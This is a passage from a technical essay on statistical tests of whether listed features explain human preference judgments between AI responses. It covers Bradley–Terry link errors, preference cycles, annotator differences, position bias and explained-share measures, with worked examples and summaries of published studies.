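The link is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is logistic, which may be wrong even if the scores are right. Suppose annotators click at random on 10% of pairs, so that the true probability is 0.05 + 0.9σ(d) for a score difference of d. If most pairs are close, the fitted score differences shrink by about 10%. A response that scores 4 above each of its opponents then has a fitted lead of 3.6, and the model predicts that it will win 292 of 300 judgments. It wins about 280, which is 4.3 standard deviations too few. The maximum test would flag the response as disliked, although random clicking caused the shortfall.

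Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether any set of free scores fits the data under a chosen link. They fit the scores to half of each pair's comparisons and use the other half to estimate the squared gap between the true and fitted probabilities. Suppose the second half contains ten comparisons of a pair, the first item wins seven of them, and its fitted probability of winning is 50%. The raw squared gap is then 0.2² = 0.04. Chance alone would produce part of that, so the test uses an unbiased estimate, which here is 7×6/(10×9) + 0.5² − 2×0.5×0.7 = 0.017. The test adds up these estimates over all pairs and takes its threshold from simulated data in which the model is true.

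They applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, now Arena, using the 5 to 21 most frequently compared language models. They split the data at random many times, and the test statistic exceeded its 5% threshold in about 10% of splits for small groups of language models, but in about 60% for all 21. The splits reuse the same votes, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from independent datasets. If the Bradley–Terry model were true and the thresholds were accurate, at least 60% of splits would exceed them in at most 8% of datasets. This is moderate evidence against the Bradley–Terry model for the larger group.

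The alternative hypothesis includes every other set of pairwise probabilities, so the rejection could be due to cycles rather than the logistic link. Makur and Singh also counted the two orders of presentation separately, though the model treats them as equivalent, so a preference for the first response could have contributed too. Thurstone's normal link did no better with 21 models, but the two links are so similar that this is little evidence about whether the link is at fault.

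With covariates, a simpler check is to group comparisons by their predicted probability and see how often the favourite wins. If the predictions are off, the analyst can replace the logistic curve with a smooth rising curve fitted to the data. A wrong logistic assumption and intrinsic scores can both flatten the fitted curve, so its shape alone cannot identify the cause. Repeated labels can distinguish the two causes. Two annotators labelling the same comparison will agree about as often as the recalibrated probabilities imply if only the logistic assumption was wrong, and more often if responses have intrinsic scores.

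Song, Qu and colleagues, in *Semiparametric Analysis for Paired Comparisons with Covariates*, estimate scores and weights without choosing a link at all. Their method needs one continuous covariate x₀, whose range must be wide enough to outweigh everything else that affects the outcome. For each comparison, let a be 1 if item i wins and 0 otherwise, let z be the other covariates, and let f be the density of x₀ given z. They compute

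Y = (a − 1[x₀ > 0]) / f(x₀ | z)

where 1[x₀ > 0] is 1 if x₀ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weight on x₀ is set to 1, the average of Y equals the difference between the two items' scores plus the weighted sum of z, whatever the link. Least squares can therefore estimate both. In simulations with normal noise, the 95% intervals contained the true values 93% to 97% of the time, and the method performed similarly with logistic noise and with lopsided, two-peaked noise.

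This is an estimator rather than a test, but an analyst could compare the ratios between its weights with those from the logistic model. A large difference would cast doubt on the logistic link. The theory assumes that every pair of items is compared, which rules out data made up of separate pairs of responses. Length could serve as x₀ only if longer were always better, or always worse. In the real example, which covers 1,230 basketball games, Song and colleagues report that a team's win rate falls from 86% to 13% as its recent record improves relative to its opponent's. This is the reverse of the expected pattern and may be a labelling error, so the simulations are better evidence for the method.

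### Cycles

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce their choices. But if the dataset compares only A and B, the preference for A looks like unmeasured appeal in A. People have to compare all three pairs to distinguish a cycle from unmeasured appeal. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so the log odds around the cycle must add up to zero, whatever the intrinsic scores.

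Suppose 100 people judge each pair, and A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. The log odds are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.20, which add up to 1.44 with a standard error of 0.36. The sum is four standard errors from zero, and a missing covariate that only changes the responses' scores can't explain this difference.

A loop can also fail to cancel when a covariate is defined on the pair of responses. For example, the relative length difference in Arena's style control is 0.33 both for 200 words against 100 and for 400 against 200, but it is 0.60 for 400 against 100, not the 0.67 needed for the loop to cancel.

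Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, combine the evidence from every loop in the comparison graph. Their main tests are for numerical outcomes, such as the margin in a game. They fit scores by least squares, then add up the squared gaps between each pair's average margin and the difference in its fitted scores, weighted by the number of comparisons. If the graph has no loops, as in any dataset with two responses per prompt, the scores fit perfectly and the test has no power.

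The older Kendall–Smith test counts the triples in which the majority preference forms a cycle. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, it rejected in only 7.8% of datasets, barely above the rate expected by chance. The new test rejected in 81.8%. A version of the Kendall–Smith test that used the margins reached 49.6%, so much of the improvement comes from information that a plain choice between two responses doesn't contain. Singh and Davidov sketch a version of the new test for Bradley–Terry data and report encouraging preliminary experiments, but do not consider it fully satisfactory because it ignores that the outcomes are binary.

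They also tested nine National Basketball Association seasons. The test rejected in all nine, with p-values below 0.0002 in eight and 0.045 in 2023–24. The model has no term for home advantage, and injuries and trades change teams during a season, so true cycles may not be the only cause. A rejection doesn't require a literal cycle either, because scores can fail without one. Teams' involvement in cycles also didn't reliably carry over between seasons. A team involved in cycles one season had a 51% chance of being involved in the next, compared with 39% for other teams.

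### Annotators who want different things

Suppose length is the only thing that matters to anyone. For half the annotators, each extra 100 words adds 2 to a response's score, and the other half don't care. Each group follows a Bradley–Terry model with a single covariate. The pooled choices don't:

| Lead in length | First group | Second group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 88% | 50% | 69% |
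| 200 words | 98% | 50% | 74% |

If one response beats a second 69% of the time and the second beats a third 69% of the time, scores can explain the pooled choices only if the first beats the third 83% of the time. Here it does so 74% of the time. A single logistic model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons between responses of 100, 200 and 300 words would predict that the longer response wins 65% of the time when the difference is 100 words and 78% when it is 200. A 300-word response that people compare mostly with 200-word ones will then win more often than predicted and seem to have a positive intrinsic score.

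If each pair goes to randomly chosen people, the conditional-independence claim still holds for the pooled choices. When one response is 100 words longer, 69% of annotators choose it and two annotators agree 57.3% of the time, as the covariates predict. But if a company sends each pair to a single team, and the two groups work in different teams, agreement on these pairs rises to 64.5%. Intrinsic scores produced the same figures in the earlier example of repeated labels, so agreement alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The analyst needs to know who judged each pair and let the weight on length differ between groups or annotators. If the excess agreement then disappears, differences in taste were enough to explain it.

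Differences in taste can create cycles in pooled choices even when no individual's preferences are cyclic. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) uses Condorcet's example. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With three options, some mixture of people with consistent rankings can produce the choices if the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to between 1 and 2. In the earlier loop, the total was 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.85, so those people may just have had different tastes.

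Si also analyses real choices between snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If a single set of scores explained these choices, the last figure would be above 84%. One explanation is that some snacks are harder to compare, as with the rectangles discussed earlier. Another is that people rank the snacks differently, with 39% putting Fruit Snacks above KitKat even though most prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si's test measures how far the observed shares are from those that any mix of people with consistent rankings could produce, allowing for sampling error. In this experiment and another on image similarity, differences between people explained the data better than difficulty of comparison did. Neither experiment involved AI responses, but preference datasets also pool different people's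 choices.

Pooling also changes what a score means. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) point out in *The Sign Estimator* that the pooled probability is an average of logistic functions, which is generally not logistic itself. In their example, one group mildly likes an option and a smaller group strongly dislikes it. If 70% of people score the option 1 and 30% score it −5, its average score is −0.8. But about 51% of choices favour it over an option scored zero, so its fitted score is slightly positive. Aouad and colleagues show that when feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average that gives less influence to people with strong preferences. An intrinsic score estimated from pooled data may therefore not describe how much people like the response on average.

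### Unstable answers and the order of presentation

Some annotators may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such comparisons, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, they attribute 25 to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to opinions that people formed on the spot. Those attributions are judgment calls. The 44 cases were also chosen because the ratings differed, so the proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole.

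They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. This inconsistency was not just random noise, because the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But these are ratings of single items, and a rating can move by 15 points without changing which of two responses someone prefers.

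Random instability alone is unlikely to be mistaken for an intrinsic score, except through the link problem described above. It mostly reduces the test's power. If 20% of answers are coin tosses, every departure from an even split shrinks by a fifth, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many judgments.

A preference for whichever response comes first is more dangerous because it can inflate a response's score. If appearing first adds 0.4, a response that always comes first will win about 240 of 400 judgments against equally good opponents, just like the earlier response with an intrinsic score of about 0.4. Collecting more labels in the same order will only strengthen the false evidence. Randomising the order and including screen position as a covariate fixes this. If a response always appears in the same position in the dataset, its own appeal can't be separated from the effect of position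 without assuming that position has the same effect on other responses.

Asking some people to judge the same pair again later, with the order of the responses reversed, can also help show whether disagreement comes from random choices or from stable differences in taste. Suppose a pair splits people 60 to 40. If every person has a 60% chance of choosing the first response each time, a person's two answers will agree 52% of the time. If people have settled but different tastes, each person's two answers will always agree. Two different people agree 52% of the time either way, so collecting one label each from several people can't distinguish the two cases. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks miss people who interpret the question differently. One person may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may always take it to mean "emotionally supportive", and both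 will give stable answers.

### Correlated labels from one annotator

Forty thousand judgments from 200 people contain less information than 40,000 judgments from different people. If each person gives m labels and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose people on average don't care about length, but the rate at which individual annotators choose the longer response varies around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The correlation between two labels from the same annotator is then only 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01. But with 200 labels per person, the variance of the average is three times what it would be if the labels were independent, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.7. A nominal 5% test of whether people on average care about length would reject about 26%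 of the time.

The solution is to treat people, not judgments, as the independent observations. Si's test does this, and so allows one person's repeated answers to be correlated. For the test that predicts residuals, let S_a be the sum of f·r over annotator a's judgments, where f is the predicted residual and r the actual one. The statistic becomes

Z = Σ S_a / √(Σ S_a²)

The bootstrap for the maximum test can multiply all of one annotator's residuals by the same random number, which reproduces the correlation between them. Both corrections need at least several dozen annotators, none of whom contributes a large share of the labels. If each annotator judges a given response only once, this correlation has little effect on the ratio for that response, but the covariates' weights and any total over the whole dataset still need the correction.

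### An order for the checks

The checks should start with problems that distort all the later checks. If the test no longer rejects after some step, the problem addressed at that step is enough to explain the rejection, but it may not be the actual cause. For example, if medium-length responses tend to be warmest, a flexible effect of length can absorb the effect of unmeasured warmth.

1. Calculate standard errors and thresholds by annotator, and make sure that repeated labels of a pair come from different people.
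2. Add a term for screen position. If the order was not random, find out how the interface chose it.
3. Fit a flexible function of the covariates, including interactions with the kind of prompt, and choose its flexibility on prompts left out of the fit.
4. Compare predicted with actual win rates, and replace the logistic link if they disagree.
5. Let the weights differ between annotators or groups. If possible, ask some people to judge the same pairs twice, to see whether their answers are stable.
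6. Where people compared three or more responses to a prompt in a closed loop, check whether the log odds cancel. This comes after the check on annotators because a mixture of tastes can produce a cycle.
7. Test for intrinsic scores on prompts that played no part in the earlier choices, using repeated labels or several opponents per response.

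## How much of human preference measured features account for

Even after these checks, a rejection shows only that the covariates miss something. With enough data, a test will reject almost any list of covariates, so it is more useful to estimate how much they miss. An analyst can do this by comparing how well the covariates predict people's choices with how well the best possible predictor could. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a named paper reports them.

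### The explained share

The explained share is the improvement in held-out log loss from the covariates, divided by the improvement from the best available predictor. Both improvements are relative to guessing 50/50 on every pair, which gives a log loss of 0.693:

explained share = (0.693 − loss of covariate model) / (0.693 − loss of best available predictor)

If the covariates reach 0.620 and a neural reward model reaches 0.580, the share is 0.073/0.113, or 65%.

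The measure comes from economics. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) calls this ratio a theory's completeness and allows any measure of prediction error. In one application, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people judge risk, predicted these valuations with a mean squared error of 67.4, compared with 103.8 for a naive rule that predicted each lottery's expected value.

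To estimate how low the prediction error could go, the researchers predicted each held-out valuation with the average of the other valuations of the same lottery, a method they call table lookup. Its error was 65.6, because students disagreed a great deal about the same lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, with an error of 67.4, was therefore 95% complete. By contrast, the best model of how people imitate random coin flips was only 24% complete. The 95% figure is uncertain because the two errors differ by only 1.8 and have standard errors of 4.5 and 3.0, though some of that uncertainty cancels because both errors come from the same data.

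Fudenberg and colleagues give the best predictor the same features that the theory uses. This restriction loses no information in their case, because two prizes and a probability describe a lottery completely. For AI responses, a ceiling based on the covariates alone would test only whether the formula combining them is right, so the best predictor has to use the texts themselves as input. If the covariates fully explain preferences, the right function of them will predict as well as the best possible predictor of that kind, which gives it a share of exactly 100%.

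The share also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Fudenberg and colleagues also predicted people's first moves in simple games. One model mispredicted 49% of moves in one set of games and 44% in another, but its completeness was nearly the same (68% and 67%) because the first set was harder to predict. In a third set, where one move was clearly better against a random opponent, completeness was 97%. In reward modelling, a few covariates might likewise account for nearly all choices between a careful and a careless answer but few choices between two careful ones.

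A model can also get a high share by being flexible enough to fit almost any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, based on how closely a model can fit made-up datasets. A reward model with thousands of embedding numbers would fit most of them, so its high share would be much less informative than the same share for a dozen named features.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several problems where economic models were nearly complete, including choices between lotteries and cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These results give little reason to expect the same for preferences between AI responses, because no short list of numbers describes a text as completely as three numbers describe a lottery.

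### A better ceiling from repeated labels

A neural reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its loss is higher than the lowest possible loss. If a perfect predictor would reach a loss of 0.550 in the example, the covariates' share would fall from 65% to 51%. A share measured against a reward model is therefore an upper limit, apart from sampling error. A badly trained reward model inflates the covariates' share, which would reach 100% if the model predicted only as well as the covariates.

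Repeated labels can provide a ceiling that doesn't depend on any model. Table lookup would predict each annotator's choice from the choices of other people who judged the same pair. The lottery data had nearly 180 valuations per lottery, but preference datasets have at most a few labels per pair. With four labels, the three used to predict the fourth will often agree by chance. Table lookup then predicts their choice with certainty, and the log loss is infinite if the fourth annotator disagrees.

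Squared error avoids this problem and requires only two labels per pair. Suppose a share q of people prefer the first response. The best prediction is q, which has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), and two annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The lowest possible squared error is therefore half the disagreement rate, no matter how q varies between pairs.

If two annotators disagree on 35% of pairs, the lowest possible squared error is 0.175. Predicting 50% for every pair gives 0.25, so a model can reduce the error by at most 0.075. A covariate model with a squared error of 0.215 achieves 0.035 of that reduction, or 47%.

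The disagreement rate gives only a range for the lowest possible log loss. With 35% disagreement, the minimum is 0.485 if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and 0.535 if every pair splits people 77 to 23. A covariate model with a log loss of 0.620 would then have a share between 35% and 46%, compared with 65% when measured against the reward model.

This ceiling applies to predicting the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator. Someone who knew each annotator's tastes could do better. MultiPref has four labels per pair, which would be enough to calculate such a ceiling, but nobody appears to have published one for AI responses.

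### Feature regressions on human choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used a regression to predict human preferences from labelled features of the responses. This approach can find only the effects of features the researchers chose in advance. Later methods derive the features from the preference data. For example, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices in individual pairs of responses, then merges similar principles and ranks them.

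The most informative results on how much of human preference measured features explain come from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). They compute the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such a list through a few active features, summarises the difference with 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 reads examples and describes each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". A logistic regression predicts the human choice from the feature values, and they compare it with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta.

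The main comparison covers five datasets of human judgments. The Reddit judgments are upvotes on comments rather than choices between AI responses. Movva and colleagues report AUC instead of log loss. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which the second response won, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share of AUC gain | Rough share of log loss gain |
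|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% | 85% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% | 60% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% | 50% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% | 40% |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% | 10% |

On average, the 32 features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain in AUC over guessing. The last column squares each AUC share to estimate the share of the gain in log loss, which averages about half. These estimates are rough and are not published results. They assume well-calibrated models, for which the gain in AUC is roughly proportional to the spread of the predicted probabilities, and the gain in log loss is roughly proportional to the square of that spread.

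The 93% for Arena doesn't necessarily mean that the features explain Arena votes well, because the reward model's AUC there is only 0.716, the lowest of the five. Either the votes are mostly unpredictable, in which case the features capture most of what anyone could predict, or the reward model misses a lot too. Arena has only one vote per pair, so it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

Data preparation also affects the results. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may dominate people's choices on those prompts and embeddings probably don't capture it. The features would probably have accounted for a smaller share if those prompts had been included. For PRISM, the regression used only the best-rated and worst-rated answers to each prompt, which makes the choices easier to predict.

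The named concepts may account for less of human preference than the table suggests, because the regression uses the autoencoder's numbers, not GPT-5's descriptions of them. To check the descriptions, a second language model judged which response in a pair fitted each one better. Its judgments correlated with the autoencoder's numbers at only 0.33 on average, and about 20 of the 32 descriptions per dataset passed a significance test.

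### What the gap could consist of

Movva and colleagues measured how well preferences can be predicted, but did not test whether the 32 features fully explain them. The 0.20 gap in AUC for Anthropic's data is too large to be chance, since the standard error would be about 0.02 with only 1,000 held-out pairs. A weighted sum of the features therefore misses much of what is predictable, which could have several causes.

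About 0.06 of the gap in AUC appears when the autoencoder reduces the embedding to 32 features. The other 0.14 is the difference between the full embedding and the reward model, so adding more features from the same embedding would not remove it, at least in a linear model. Part of this difference arises because a feature's appeal depends on the prompt. Letting the weights on the embedding vary with the prompt raised its AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues suggest that whether a response is correct for its prompt may account for some of the remainder.

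They also ran a regression that comes closer to testing completeness. For each of five datasets, with PKU-SafeRLHF in place of PRISM, they combined the ten strongest features from their own method with ten from *Inverse Constitutional AI* and controlled for length. Across the datasets, 34 of their 50 features remained significant, as did 21 of the 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, including six of the ten on Anthropic's data. Neither set of ten was therefore complete, at least in a linear formula.

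People's own explanations also point to missing features. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they preferred a response. A language model checked 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active in each pair and judged that 60% matched at least one, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. The other 40% matched none of the active features, though many explanations were short or vague, and people often don't know why they chose something.

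A feature can have a large weight even if people don't care about the feature itself. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the prompt, so the missing covariate was probably relevance. Weights also vary between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on Anthropic's data.

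Part of a gap can also come from using the wrong formula, even when no covariate is missing. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied how people combine ratings of separate criteria, such as a hotel's rooms and location, into an overall rating. They compared linear regression with a model that assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. The flexible model reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69%. This improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings, so the linear formula would have looked almost adequate if they had compared only total errors. Kitch and Shah used hotel ratings rather than choices between responses, and they did not test whether their list of criteria was complete.

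To separate these causes in preference data, an analyst can fit a series of models to the same comparisons:

| Model | Log loss | Share of possible improvement added |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | |
| Weighted sum of the covariates | 0.620 | 45% |
| Flexible function of the covariates | 0.605 | 9% |
| Reward model that reads the texts | 0.580 | 15% |
| Best possible, from repeated labels | 0.530 | 31% |

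In this example, the 9% is due to the wrong formula. The 15%, which is the difference between the flexible function and the reward model, comes from something in the texts that the covariates don't capture, as long as the analyst trained the flexible function well. The last 31% is predictable in principle, but no model has learned to predict it, so it could be due to either cause. Only the 15% is evidence that the list of covariates is incomplete. With a standard error, that difference provides a test much like the ones that predict residuals.

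### Lists of reasons and named dimensions

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories of preference capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences. That figure is a share of the explanations GPT-4o proposed for human votes, and does not measure how fully the categories explain the votes. For each of 18,319 human votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o saw both responses and the winner and listed preferences that could explain the choice. This produced 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the votes covered more than 89% of the distinct preferences.

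That figure measures how well the categories cover GPT-4o's list, not how well they predict votes. If people had voted at random, GPT-4o would still have generated a reason for each vote, and a few categories could still have covered most of the reasons. The categories also don't determine which response should win. Thoroughness appears in 39% of the votes and conciseness in 15%, so one of them is often available as a reason whichever response wins.

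Vodrahalli and colleagues also showed 50 people some of the votes, told them which response had won, and asked why. People could choose from options that included reasons from GPT-4o and "other reason(s)", and they chose "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. But they were explaining other people's choices and already knew the winner. The study didn't test the full-explanation hypothesis. It also didn't use the categories to predict held-out votes, so neither the 11% nor the 8.35% measures how far the explained share falls short of 100%.

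People can also approve of explanations that don't improve prediction. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to name ten dimensions on which moral dilemmas or films differ, such as privacy or emotional depth. About 900 people each made 20 choices. In one version of the film experiment, participants also confirmed or removed the model's guesses about their tastes. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries of their preferences, but the corrections did not improve predictions (accuracy changed by −0.7 percentage points).

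The ten dimensions helped to predict human choices. On held-out choices, a model restricted to them was 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films than one restricted to ten random combinations of the embedding numbers. Random combinations are a weak baseline. Compared with the ten combinations that capture the most variation in the texts, the ten dimensions did better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Both comparisons are between ten-number summaries of the same embedding, so they do not measure how much of the predictable variation in choices the dimensions miss.

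Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for AI responses, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but collected no human choices between the responses. These dimensions captured 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. They could still predict preferences well, because people may not care about most of the ways two texts differ.

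*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of items. The language model names the features on which two items differ and judges which item has more of each. A variant of the Bradley–Terry model then estimates each item's score on each feature. Because the language model is more likely to mention a feature when the difference is large, the variant treats an unmentioned feature as evidence that the two items score similarly on it.

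The method's main test used 200 artificial cover letters with 18 planted features, so the complete list was known. Two of the 18 served as controls, and the method recovered the other 16. A language model given the whole dataset at once and asked to list the features directly missed some and merged others. A list that a language model writes in one go may therefore be incomplete even when the true list is short. Arnaudo and colleagues also applied the method to real online debates, where the features it found were about as accurate as established methods at predicting which arguments persuaded people. Neither experiment tested whether features fully explain human preferences between AI responses.

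### Experiments that change one feature

A regression on existing data can't separate the effect of sustainability from that of relevance if the two usually occur together. An experiment can separate them by showing people two versions of a response that differ in only one feature. If the order on the screen is random and people prefer the version with the feature more than half the time, the feature itself affects their choices for those responses.

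Changing exactly one feature of a text is difficult in practice. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines whether human feedback could explain why language models overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward first had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, continue thousands of scientific abstracts. They scored each word by how much more often the preference-trained version used it.

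They then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords and selected 30 pairs. In each pair, one text had many high-scoring words and the other had few. The two texts were nearly equal in length (105 and 104 words on average). They left out texts with the most notorious words, such as "delve", because people may have learned to dislike them.

In Juzek and Ward's study, participants chose the text with more high-scoring words in 52.4% of the 4,039 judgments remaining after the researchers excluded nearly half of the 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. A chi-square test gives a p-value below 0.01 but treats the judgments as independent, so Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs.

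People slightly preferred texts with many of these words, but the words themselves may not be the reason, because the model wrote the two texts separately and they could also differ in sentence structure, emphasis or detail. Replacing single words in otherwise identical texts would be a more direct test, but Juzek and Ward expected the effect to be so small that they chose pairs with large differences instead.

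A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.10, but training can greatly amplify such differences, as in the earlier example with β = 0.02.

Editing one feature of a response, even perfectly, cannot show that a list of features is complete, because the two versions are otherwise identical. Suppose people care about headings, warmth and accuracy, and a researcher adds headings to 500 responses. The two versions of each response are equally warm and accurate, so comparing them can't show that warmth and accuracy matter too. Testing each listed feature this way would not help, because no test would vary a feature missing from the list.

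Testing whether a list of features fully explains preferences requires the opposite design, in which the listed features stay fixed and everything else varies. Juzek and Ward's text pairs come close to this for a very short list, since both texts in a pair have about the same length and cover the same keywords. If length and topic fully explained people's preferences, participants would have split evenly. The 52.4% is therefore evidence against a full explanation by those two features, although Juzek and Ward were not testing for one.

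The average win rate across the 30 pairs can reveal only preferences that correlate with the word score. If people liked some texts for unrelated reasons, those preferences would favour the high-scoring text in some pairs and the low-scoring one in others, and would mostly cancel out. But each pair has about 135 judgments, so an analyst could check whether the 30 win rates vary around 50% by more than expected by chance. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. A pooled test of the 30 pairs would have about 80% power if the true win rates typically differed from 50% by four points in either direction.
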